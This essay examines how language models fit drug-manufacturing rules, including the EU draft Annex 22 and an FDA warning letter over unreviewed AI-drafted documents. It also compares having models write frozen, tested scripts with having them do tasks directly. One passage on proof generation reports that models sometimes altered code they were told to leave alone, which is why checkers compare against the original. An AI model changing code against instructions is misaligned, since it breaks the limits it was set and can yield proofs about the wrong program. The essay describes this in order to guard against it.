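The draft excludes language models on the grounds that it requires identical output. That reasoning is incomplete, because servers can now make a language model deterministic. A company that ran a fixed model on such a server would meet both general conditions, but the draft would still exclude the model by name.

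Determinism would not remove the other difficulties. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, identifies four requirements that language models would struggle to meet even if the exclusion were lifted. The company usually cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot show that the data excluded its test cases. The model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. The probability of a token is not the probability that a statement is true, so it is a poor basis for deciding when the model should answer "undecided". A vendor that hosts the model may change it without the company's knowledge. Running a downloaded model on the company's own servers would solve only the last problem.

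### A decision or a script?

Suppose a drug maker measures the active ingredient in every batch with a calibration line like the one in the first section. The draft rules out using a language model to decide from the instrument's output whether each batch is strong enough to sell, because that is a critical decision.

The company could instead have the model write a calibration script, which staff would test and freeze. They would also validate it by documenting evidence that it works reliably. No language model would be running when the script evaluated a batch. Because the script is explicitly programmed, it would seem to fall under Annex 11 even if a model wrote the first version.

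That is the natural reading, but the draft does not mention code written by a model. An inspector could argue that writing the script was a critical use, since a mistake in it could lead the company to sell a weak batch. The word "directly" in the definition of a critical use counts against this argument, because the staff's tests come between the model and the batch. A company relying on the natural reading would be wise to keep the test evidence.

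Other arrangements are harder to classify. If the script sends a technician's handwritten remarks to a language model and uses the reply to accept or reject a reading, the model is again influencing a critical result. Drapeau points out that the word "agent" does not appear in the draft, although vendors are selling agents to drug companies. An agent built on a language model would presumably count as a language model.

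Even a fitted calibration line could fall under the annex on AI. The glossary defines machine learning as optimizing a model's parameters from data, and least squares does that with a slope and an intercept. The drafters can hardly have meant to include every calibration line, but they give no minimum size or complexity for a model.

It is also unclear which rules apply when a language model advises a person who makes the decision. Two clauses in the annex allow a company to test a model less if the model informs a person's decision and the company monitors that person's performance. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output. Drapeau uses these clauses as the basis for a way to use language models in critical work, but they were written for the models that the annex covers, which do not include language models.

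### A warning about documents written by AI

In October 2025, FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. The company told them it had used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the standard instructions for making each product.

The warning letter that followed on 2 April 2026, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), cited the company for failing to review AI-drafted documents for accuracy and compliance. It did not object to drafting them with AI. If the company resumes production and uses AI for such documents, an authorized member of its quality unit, the staff who approve or reject its work, must review and clear the output. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026),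 this was the first time FDA had cited a drug maker for improperly relying on AI to meet its manufacturing obligations.

The company had also sold drugs without validating its manufacturing process, that is, without showing that the process could reliably make a product that met specifications. When the investigators pointed this out, the company replied that its AI agent had never told it about the requirement. Proofreading the agent's documents might not have revealed this omission, because a reviewer would have had to know the regulations already to notice it.

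Purolea is an extreme case. The investigators also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. We can therefore infer little from the letter about how the FDA would treat a competent laboratory that had made a subtle error with AI. The letter concerns documents, not software, but the same principle would probably apply to a calibration script written by a model. Someone at the company would have to understand the script well enough to approve it.

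### The industry's reply

Many drug companies consider the European exclusion too broad. Drapeau begins their case by noting that drug manufacturing already depends on things that vary. For example, tests that measure a drug's strength by its effect on living cells give different results each time. Regulators accept these tests once a company has measured the variation, set limits for it and shown that it can keep the test within them.

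For example, if runs of a cell-based test are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10%, the average of four has a standard deviation of 10% / √4 = 5%. The laboratory can therefore choose the number of runs that gives the precision it needs. It can also test a reference sample of known strength alongside each batch, which would reveal a shift affecting every run.

This is a good argument against requiring identical output for its own sake, but a weaker argument that language models are like assays. Averaging reduces random error, but four runs of a model may all misread a unit in the same way. When runs differ, they may have used different methods, like the agents that measured trading volume in dollars or in shares, and averaging their results would not answer either question. A laboratory could still test a model on many known cases, but it would have to show that those cases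 covered the kinds of mistake the model makes.

Drapeau's second comparison is with people, who may reach different conclusions from the same information on different days. Companies train their employees, test them on specific tasks, monitor their work and make a named person responsible for each decision, rather than validating them. Drapeau proposes qualifying a person and a language model together as a unit. The qualification would apply to one person using one version of one system for one task, and the company would have to reassess it if any of these changed.

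Makers of sterile drugs already test their filling process by having staff run all of it with a liquid that feeds bacteria in place of the drug, then checking whether anything grows. The process fails if either the staff are careless or the room is contaminated. A company might test its review of a language model's output in a similar way, by inserting invented references or altered facts and measuring how many the reviewer catches under normal time pressure.

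Such tests would be far more informative than a certificate from a training course. But Drapeau acknowledges that the reviewer sees only a finished document and may be unable to tell how the model produced it. People also tend to trust automated systems too readily.

Human review can fail even when people look at every output. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European company that used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Its quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that one site's problems had never been rated high, although some should have been. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site packaged drugs, so its reports lacked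 words such as "sterile" that the tool associated with serious problems.

No reviewer could have seen that pattern in a single report. A fixed rule could have stopped the tool from rating reports from sites absent from its training data, and the company later introduced a formal assessment for each new site. The draft's requirement to monitor whether inputs still match the intended use addresses the same problem.

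The requirement that a model perform at least as well as the process it replaces may cause problems for companies too. According to Drapeau, most have never measured how often their own staff make mistakes, so they have no error rate to compare with the model's.

### Will the exclusion survive?

The consultation on the draft ended in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations* reports that many respondents opposed banning particular technologies outright and preferred requirements that depend on intended use and risk.

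EMA responded by holding a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was public, and the drafting group met privately on the second. According to *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's page for the event, the agency is still considering the comments and wants advice on possible guardrails, which are controls that prevent or catch unacceptable output. In the calibration example, one guardrail would be a rule that rejects any reading above the strongest standard.

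The agency asked the experts how reliably guardrails can detect invented data, what happens to them when the underlying model changes, and how much human oversight they would still need. It also raised the possibility that no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough for some critical decisions, or that the effort would be out of proportion to the benefit. The EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional associations for all six topics on the public day, so the evidence presented there probably leaned towards allowing more uses.

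Under their work plan, the EMA inspectors are due to give the European Commission a final text of Annex 22 in the last quarter of 2026. In early November, the annex was still a consultation draft, and its published wording still excluded language models from critical uses.

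## When should a model write the rules instead of doing the task?

Rules used to take a lot of work to write because of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A language model can draft rules or a script in minutes, so they are now practical for much smaller jobs. The laboratory still has to find the mistakes in the draft, and it can divide that work between people, models and rules in several ways.

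### A model drafts rules and an expert corrects them

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025), in *GOFAI meets Generative AI*, used language models to write knowledge bases in Prolog, a programming language that answers questions by backward chaining through stored facts and rules. Their procedure has six steps:

1. The user names a topic, such as Plato, and limits how far the search may spread.
2. A program prompts the model for related concepts and the relations between them.
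3. The program turns each relation into a line of Prolog, such as developed_by(theory_of_forms, plato), and keeps the model's explanation as a comment.
4. It repeats the request for each new concept until it reaches the limit, and removes duplicates.
5. Prolog software checks the syntax.
6. An expert reads the file and corrects it.

The researchers generated files of nearly 300 lines on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy, then checked ten random lines from each against reference works. Before any expert corrections, Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 248 of the 250 lines right (99.2%) and GPT-4.1 got 249 (99.6%). At 99.2%, a 300-line file contains two or three wrong lines, and the expert has to read all 300 to find them.

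The topics were famous ones, such as Kafka and the First World War, which would have appeared many times in a model's training data. Also, most of the lines were facts, not if-then rules. An expert can check a fact by itself, but a rule also has to work with the other rules, as XCON's maintainers found. In a separate test, the files for another 25 topics all loaded and returned an answer to a query, but any concept counted as an answer, so a file with one valid line would have passed.

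An expert who reads a draft is also more likely to notice a false line than a missing one. Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026), in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, show how much can be missing. They automated one researcher's method for analyzing the light that semiconductor films emit. After building a first version, they asked her 30 questions, and seven of her answers contradicted it. The first version required a fit with an R² (a measure of how closely a curve follows the data) of at least 0.95, while she accepted about 0.90 and judged it by eye. It also fitted one curve to the whole range, while she fitted two and split them where the signal saturates. She had never written any of this down, so no model could have learned it from her notes.

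*Initial Investigation of LLM-Assisted Development of Rule-Based Clinical NLP System* (2025) uses a model to find relevant passages in patients' notes and pick out their key terms, which then go into the rules. The rules are therefore based on real text, but only from the notes in the sample.

### A model proposes answers and rules test them

XPS 2, Laczkovich's design for diagnosing equipment faults, lets a language model suggest causes but not decide between them. A rule-based controller uses formal rules and trusted outside tools to test each suggestion, and only suggestions that pass can influence the decision.

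*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) applies the same idea to proving that a computer program will eventually stop. One of its examples is a loop that subtracts 1 from x and adds 1 to y for as long as x is above zero. A proof needs a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. Here x will do and y will not. The steps are:

1. The model proposes a quantity and inserts it into the program.
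2. A checker compares the rest of the program with the original.
3. It confirms that every statement the proof needs is present.
4. It tries to prove those statements.
5. If any check fails, the error message goes into the next prompt.

The comparison with the original is included because models sometimes changed code despite instructions to leave it alone. Without this comparison, a model could produce a valid proof about a different loop.

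Such checks can be very fast. Those in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) take about 22 to 25 milliseconds each, but they cannot establish that an answer addresses the right problem or starts from valid premises. Suppose a model misreads an instrument reading of 0.51 as 0.57 and proposes a concentration of 5.6 mg/L. A rule that puts 5.6 back into the calibration line gets 0.57, which matches the model's reading, so it accepts the answer. To catch the error, the rule has to take the reading from the instrument's file.

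A rule can also be too weak to catch important errors. A rule that concentrations must be positive would accept 50 mg/L for the same sample. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in software proofs, where a checker may accept a proof of a statement that implies almost nothing about the program. One remedy is to test the rule on both correct and deliberately wrong outputs, and to tighten it if it accepts a wrong one. Even good rules cover only what somebody has encoded, and many wrong structures passed all four of the NMR agent's checks.

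This design is most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. In the calibration task, checking an answer means applying the formula, so the laboratory could just use the formula to get the answer.

### A model writes a script that staff test and freeze

*Compiled AI* puts each generated program through four tests before saving it: a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run, and a comparison of its output with known answers. If a program fails, the model rewrites it with the error message in the prompt. On 400 tasks that involved choosing the right function and filling in its inputs, every program passed the syntax check and the trial run at the first attempt. Sixteen programs (4%) gave wrong answers, which only the comparison with known answers caught.

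| Design | Errors it catches | Errors that pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Expert corrects drafted rules | False statements the expert recognizes | Missing rules, and rules that are sound alone but clash |
| Rules test proposed answers | Answers that break a rule | Wrong answers that satisfy every rule |
| Staff test and freeze a script | Mistakes that affect a test case | Mistakes in untested situations, and later changes in the data |

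### Frozen code compared with a model in the loop

One of the most direct comparisons comes from evaluating search engines, which requires grading how well each document answers a query. Many researchers now have a language model do this grading. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) instead had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short Python programs for each query. Each program looks for words and patterns in a document and answers fixed questions, such as whether the document is on topic and whether it contains an exact answer. A formula turns these answers into a grade, and the final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down.

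The table shows how well the programs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with human assessors on the four collections the researchers kept for the final test. Claude graded the documents directly. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. In most of these comparisons, the researchers treat gaps below 0.04 as ties.

| Collection | Programs | Sonnet 5.5 | Programs, given 16 graded examples | Sonnet 5.5, given the same examples |
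|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages, 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Web passages, 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| News articles | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Coronavirus papers | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The programs graded short passages about as well as direct grading by a model, at least with examples, but did worse on long documents with detailed requirements. The comparison somewhat favours the programs, because the model that wrote them was stronger than the one that graded directly. The researchers also used the human grades to pick examples of every grade, which a laboratory with no graded work could not do.

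A typical miss involved the query "what is cold bridging". One relevant passage described anything in a wall that isn't insulation as a bridge that heat and cold can cross. All three programs searched for phrases such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge", found none and graded the passage irrelevant, while Sonnet graded it correctly. Sonnet made the opposite mistake on a query about the name for a baby nurse, when it accepted a passage explaining that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse".

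The programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per query to write, and then graded all of a query's documents in under a second. They became cheaper than Sonnet at about 200 to 350 documents. A capable model had to write them, since programs written by the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the assessors significantly less.

*Compiled AI* reports a much lower break-even point on its function-choosing tasks. Generating a program took 9,600 tokens and each direct answer from Claude Opus 4.5 took 552, so the program used fewer tokens after about 17 cases (9,600 / 552). The program also took 4.5 milliseconds per case, while a direct answer took about two seconds. But this calculation leaves out paying people to specify and check the program, which usually costs far more than the tokens.

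On 5,680 scanned invoices from many vendors, fixed text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, while the model extracted 80.0%. A saved program that called the model only to read the fields also scored 80.0%, with less than half the typical delay.

In *Scout*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) found a similar division of labour for long documents such as court opinions and financial filings. Generated programs that extracted the answer themselves were right 29% of the time. When the programs only located the relevant passage and a model read it, accuracy rose to 90%, about the same as for an agent that worked through each whole document. For 1,000 documents, they project a cost of $0.20 to $3.43 per question, compared with $206 to $2,338 for the agent.

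To measure repeatability, Adamidis and colleagues ran their tool and three commercial models four times each on the same light spectra. The task was to estimate an exponent that describes how brightness rises with laser power. The tool gave 1.025 every time. GPT-5.5 gave values from 0.899 to 1.000, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 1.001 to 1.025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid fit. The tool took 34 seconds per run, and the models took between two and five minutes. But the tool contained the researcher's method, while the models received only a plain request, so the missing instructions explain part of the gap.

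### When do the rules pay for themselves?

A laboratory can estimate this with a short calculation. Let F be the cost of writing and testing the rules, c the running cost per case, e the error rate and L the loss from each error. Rules also leave a share u of the cases unhandled, and a person deals with each of those at a cost of h. For N cases,

cost with the model = N × (c_model + e_model × L)

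cost with rules = F + N × (c_rules + e_rules × L + u × h).

The two are equal when

N = F / [(c_model − c_rules) + (e_model − e_rules) × L − u × h].

The expression in square brackets is the saving per case. If it is positive, rules are cheaper beyond N cases. If it is zero or negative, they are never cheaper.

Suppose F is $2,000, the model costs $0.02 per case and the rules cost nothing to run. The model is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the rules in 0.1%, and each error costs $20. With the rules, a person must also handle 5% of cases at $1 each. Per case, the rules save $0.02 in running costs and $0.08 in errors but add $0.05 for the person's work. The net saving is $0.05 per case, so the rules recover F after 40,000 cases. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

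| Change | Saving per case | Rules pay after |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.05 | 40,000 cases |
| A model writes the rules, cutting F to $200 | $0.05 | 4,000 cases |
| The language model becomes free to run | $0.03 | about 67,000 cases |
| Unhandled cases go to the language model, not a person | $0.094 | about 21,000 cases |
| The rules cannot handle 10% of cases | $0 | Never |
| Each error costs only $5 | −$0.01 | Never |
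| The rules are wrong 0.4% of the time | −$0.01 | Never |

Most of the gain comes from avoiding errors, not from avoiding the model's fee. With these values, writing rules never pays for itself if an error costs $7.50 or less. Sending cases the rules don't handle to the model lowers the cost of each from $1 to $0.12 (a $0.02 fee plus an expected loss of $0.10), assuming these cases are no harder than average.

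F may not fall all the way from $2,000 to $200, because a model speeds up writing the rules more than testing them. Adamidis and colleagues needed at most three half-hour interviews and about an hour of programming for each tool, and they describe validation as the main cost. If testing accounts for $500 of the original $2,000, the break-even point is still 10,000 cases even when writing the rules costs nothing.

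The formula also applies only if the rules don't have to be rewritten. If each version of a script costs $200 and has to process 4,000 cases to recover that cost, but the data format changes every 3,000 cases, the script costs more than it saves.

In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) converted 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables, using rules for the simple parts and Google's Gemini models for the rest. For allergies, rules handled 99.1% of cases and saved €124 of a €125 bill. For major procedures, they handled 20% and saved €11 of €53. The total saving was €321 out of €2,216. If a programmer costs €60 an hour, the total saving pays for a little over five hours' work on all the rules together, and the rules for major procedures saved money only if they took less than 11 minutes' work.

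The rules could have been worth the extra work if they made fewer errors than the models, but the study does not show whether they did. Doctors checked samples of the models' output and found 92% to 99.8% of the items correct, depending on the section. They did not check the rules' output, on the grounds that it was deterministic and could be audited, but such output can still be wrong.

### Three laboratory tasks

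**Calibration** suits a frozen script. Samples above the range of the standards need diluting whether a script or a model does the arithmetic, so they don't count towards u, which is close to zero. With F at $200 and the other values as before, the script saves $0.10 per sample and recovers its cost after 2,000 samples, or 20 working days at 100 samples a day. If the model makes no more errors than the script, the saving falls to $0.02 per sample and recovering the cost takes 100 working days. A drug maker in Europe may have to use a script anyway, because the draft rules there would keep language models out of critical decisions.

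For **a one-off analysis**, an agent will probably write code anyway, so the main decision is how much to test it. Suppose a wrong conclusion would cost $20,000, and $500 of checking lowers the chance of one from 5% to 1%. The checking reduces the expected loss by $800, so it is worth doing even if the script will never run again, but preparing the script for next year's files is not. Adamidis and colleagues also see little benefit in settling on a fixed procedure while the researcher is still exploring. However, a single analysis can contain many cases. If it classifies 10,000 records by the same criteria, N is 10,000, and a script may well be cheaper than having a model read each record.

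Rules most often fail to save money on messy free text. In the lecanemab comparison, the rule-based program misclassified 20 of 99 people and the model misclassified six. If each error costs $20, the program's extra errors cost about $2.83 per person, so the program would be cheaper only if the model cost more than that per person. *ElectroChemLLM* (2026) reports a similar result for data extraction from 121 electrochemistry papers. The rule-based tools had no fee but reached an F1 of at most 0.50, while the best model pipeline reached 0.97 for about $0.004 per paper. The rules would be the better choice only if their additional mistakes cost less than $0.004 per paper.

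Rules can still handle the easy part of such text if the program can detect when they are not enough. Schwethelm and colleagues checked for this in the section describing a patient's condition at discharge. Their program deletes every phrase its rules have recognized, and if any text is left, it sends the whole section to the model. For example, deleting "alert" and "oriented" from "alert, not oriented" would leave "not", so the section would go to the model.

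### Tests before freezing a script

The laboratory should first write down what the script has to do, including the choices that a model would otherwise make for itself. For the calibration, that means stating that the line need not pass through zero, and what happens when a reading is out of range and no sample is left to dilute. In *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026), spelling out one such step in the instructions went with less variation between the programs that models generated. The script then needs the following tests:

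1. **Known answers.** A reading of 0.51 should give 5.00 mg/L and a reading of 0.06 should give 0.50. The weak sample matters more, because it would expose a line forced through zero.
2. **Bad input.** The script should stop if a column is missing, a unit has changed or a reading exceeds 0.81. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (2026) warns that a script written for one simulation program's files, where friction on a surface is called "Cf", can run on another program's files and return empty or wrong results because the name there is "wallShearStress".
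3. **Unseen cases.** Some test cases should be ones the model did not have when it wrote the script. Lin and colleagues' rules were 1.7 percentage points less accurate on new documents than on the sample they came from. When a general agent selected the rules, the gap was 7.8 points.
4. **Deliberate faults.** Staff should put a mistake into a copy of the script, such as a wrong sign, and confirm that the tests fail. If they still pass, the tests are too weak.
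5. **A second computer.** The results should match those from the first.

Someone who knows the method should also read the code, since tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of.

The number of unseen cases needed to test the rules depends on the task. A calibration script applies the same arithmetic to every reading, so a dozen well-chosen values may be enough. Text varies much more. To be 95% confident that text rules are wrong less than 0.1% of the time, staff would need to check about 3,000 random cases and find no errors, because a program with that error rate would make no errors in that many cases about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). Checking 3,000 cases by hand could easily cost more than the $200 in the example.

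### When to rewrite it

*Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) describes software that follows a model's saved plan for operating a website. In Chundru's design, the plan should go back to the model if the website changes, the run breaks off, or the run finishes but its output does not have the expected form. The model then repairs only the broken step. In a laboratory, the equivalent events are a new file format or instrument, a crash, and a result outside the permitted range. Even a small repair to a laboratory plan creates a new version, which should pass all the old tests and a new one based on the failure.

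Library updates are another reason to retest. *BreakGuard* (2026) uses models to write tests that detect when an update breaks a program, at a median cost of less than nine cents per update. About 95% of its detections were crashes, so a laboratory should also rerun cases with known answers, in case an update changes a result without crashing the script.

A gradual rise in the share of cases the script cannot handle is easier to overlook. In the example above, the saving disappears when that share reaches 10%, so the laboratory should track the share and review the script well before then.

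Some failures don't justify changing the program. If the calibration's check solution reads too high, the analyst should recalibrate the instrument and leave the code alone. A single misjudged document is a poor reason to add a rule. Agichtein and colleagues tried four ways of correcting their programs from known errors, and none improved agreement on new passages.
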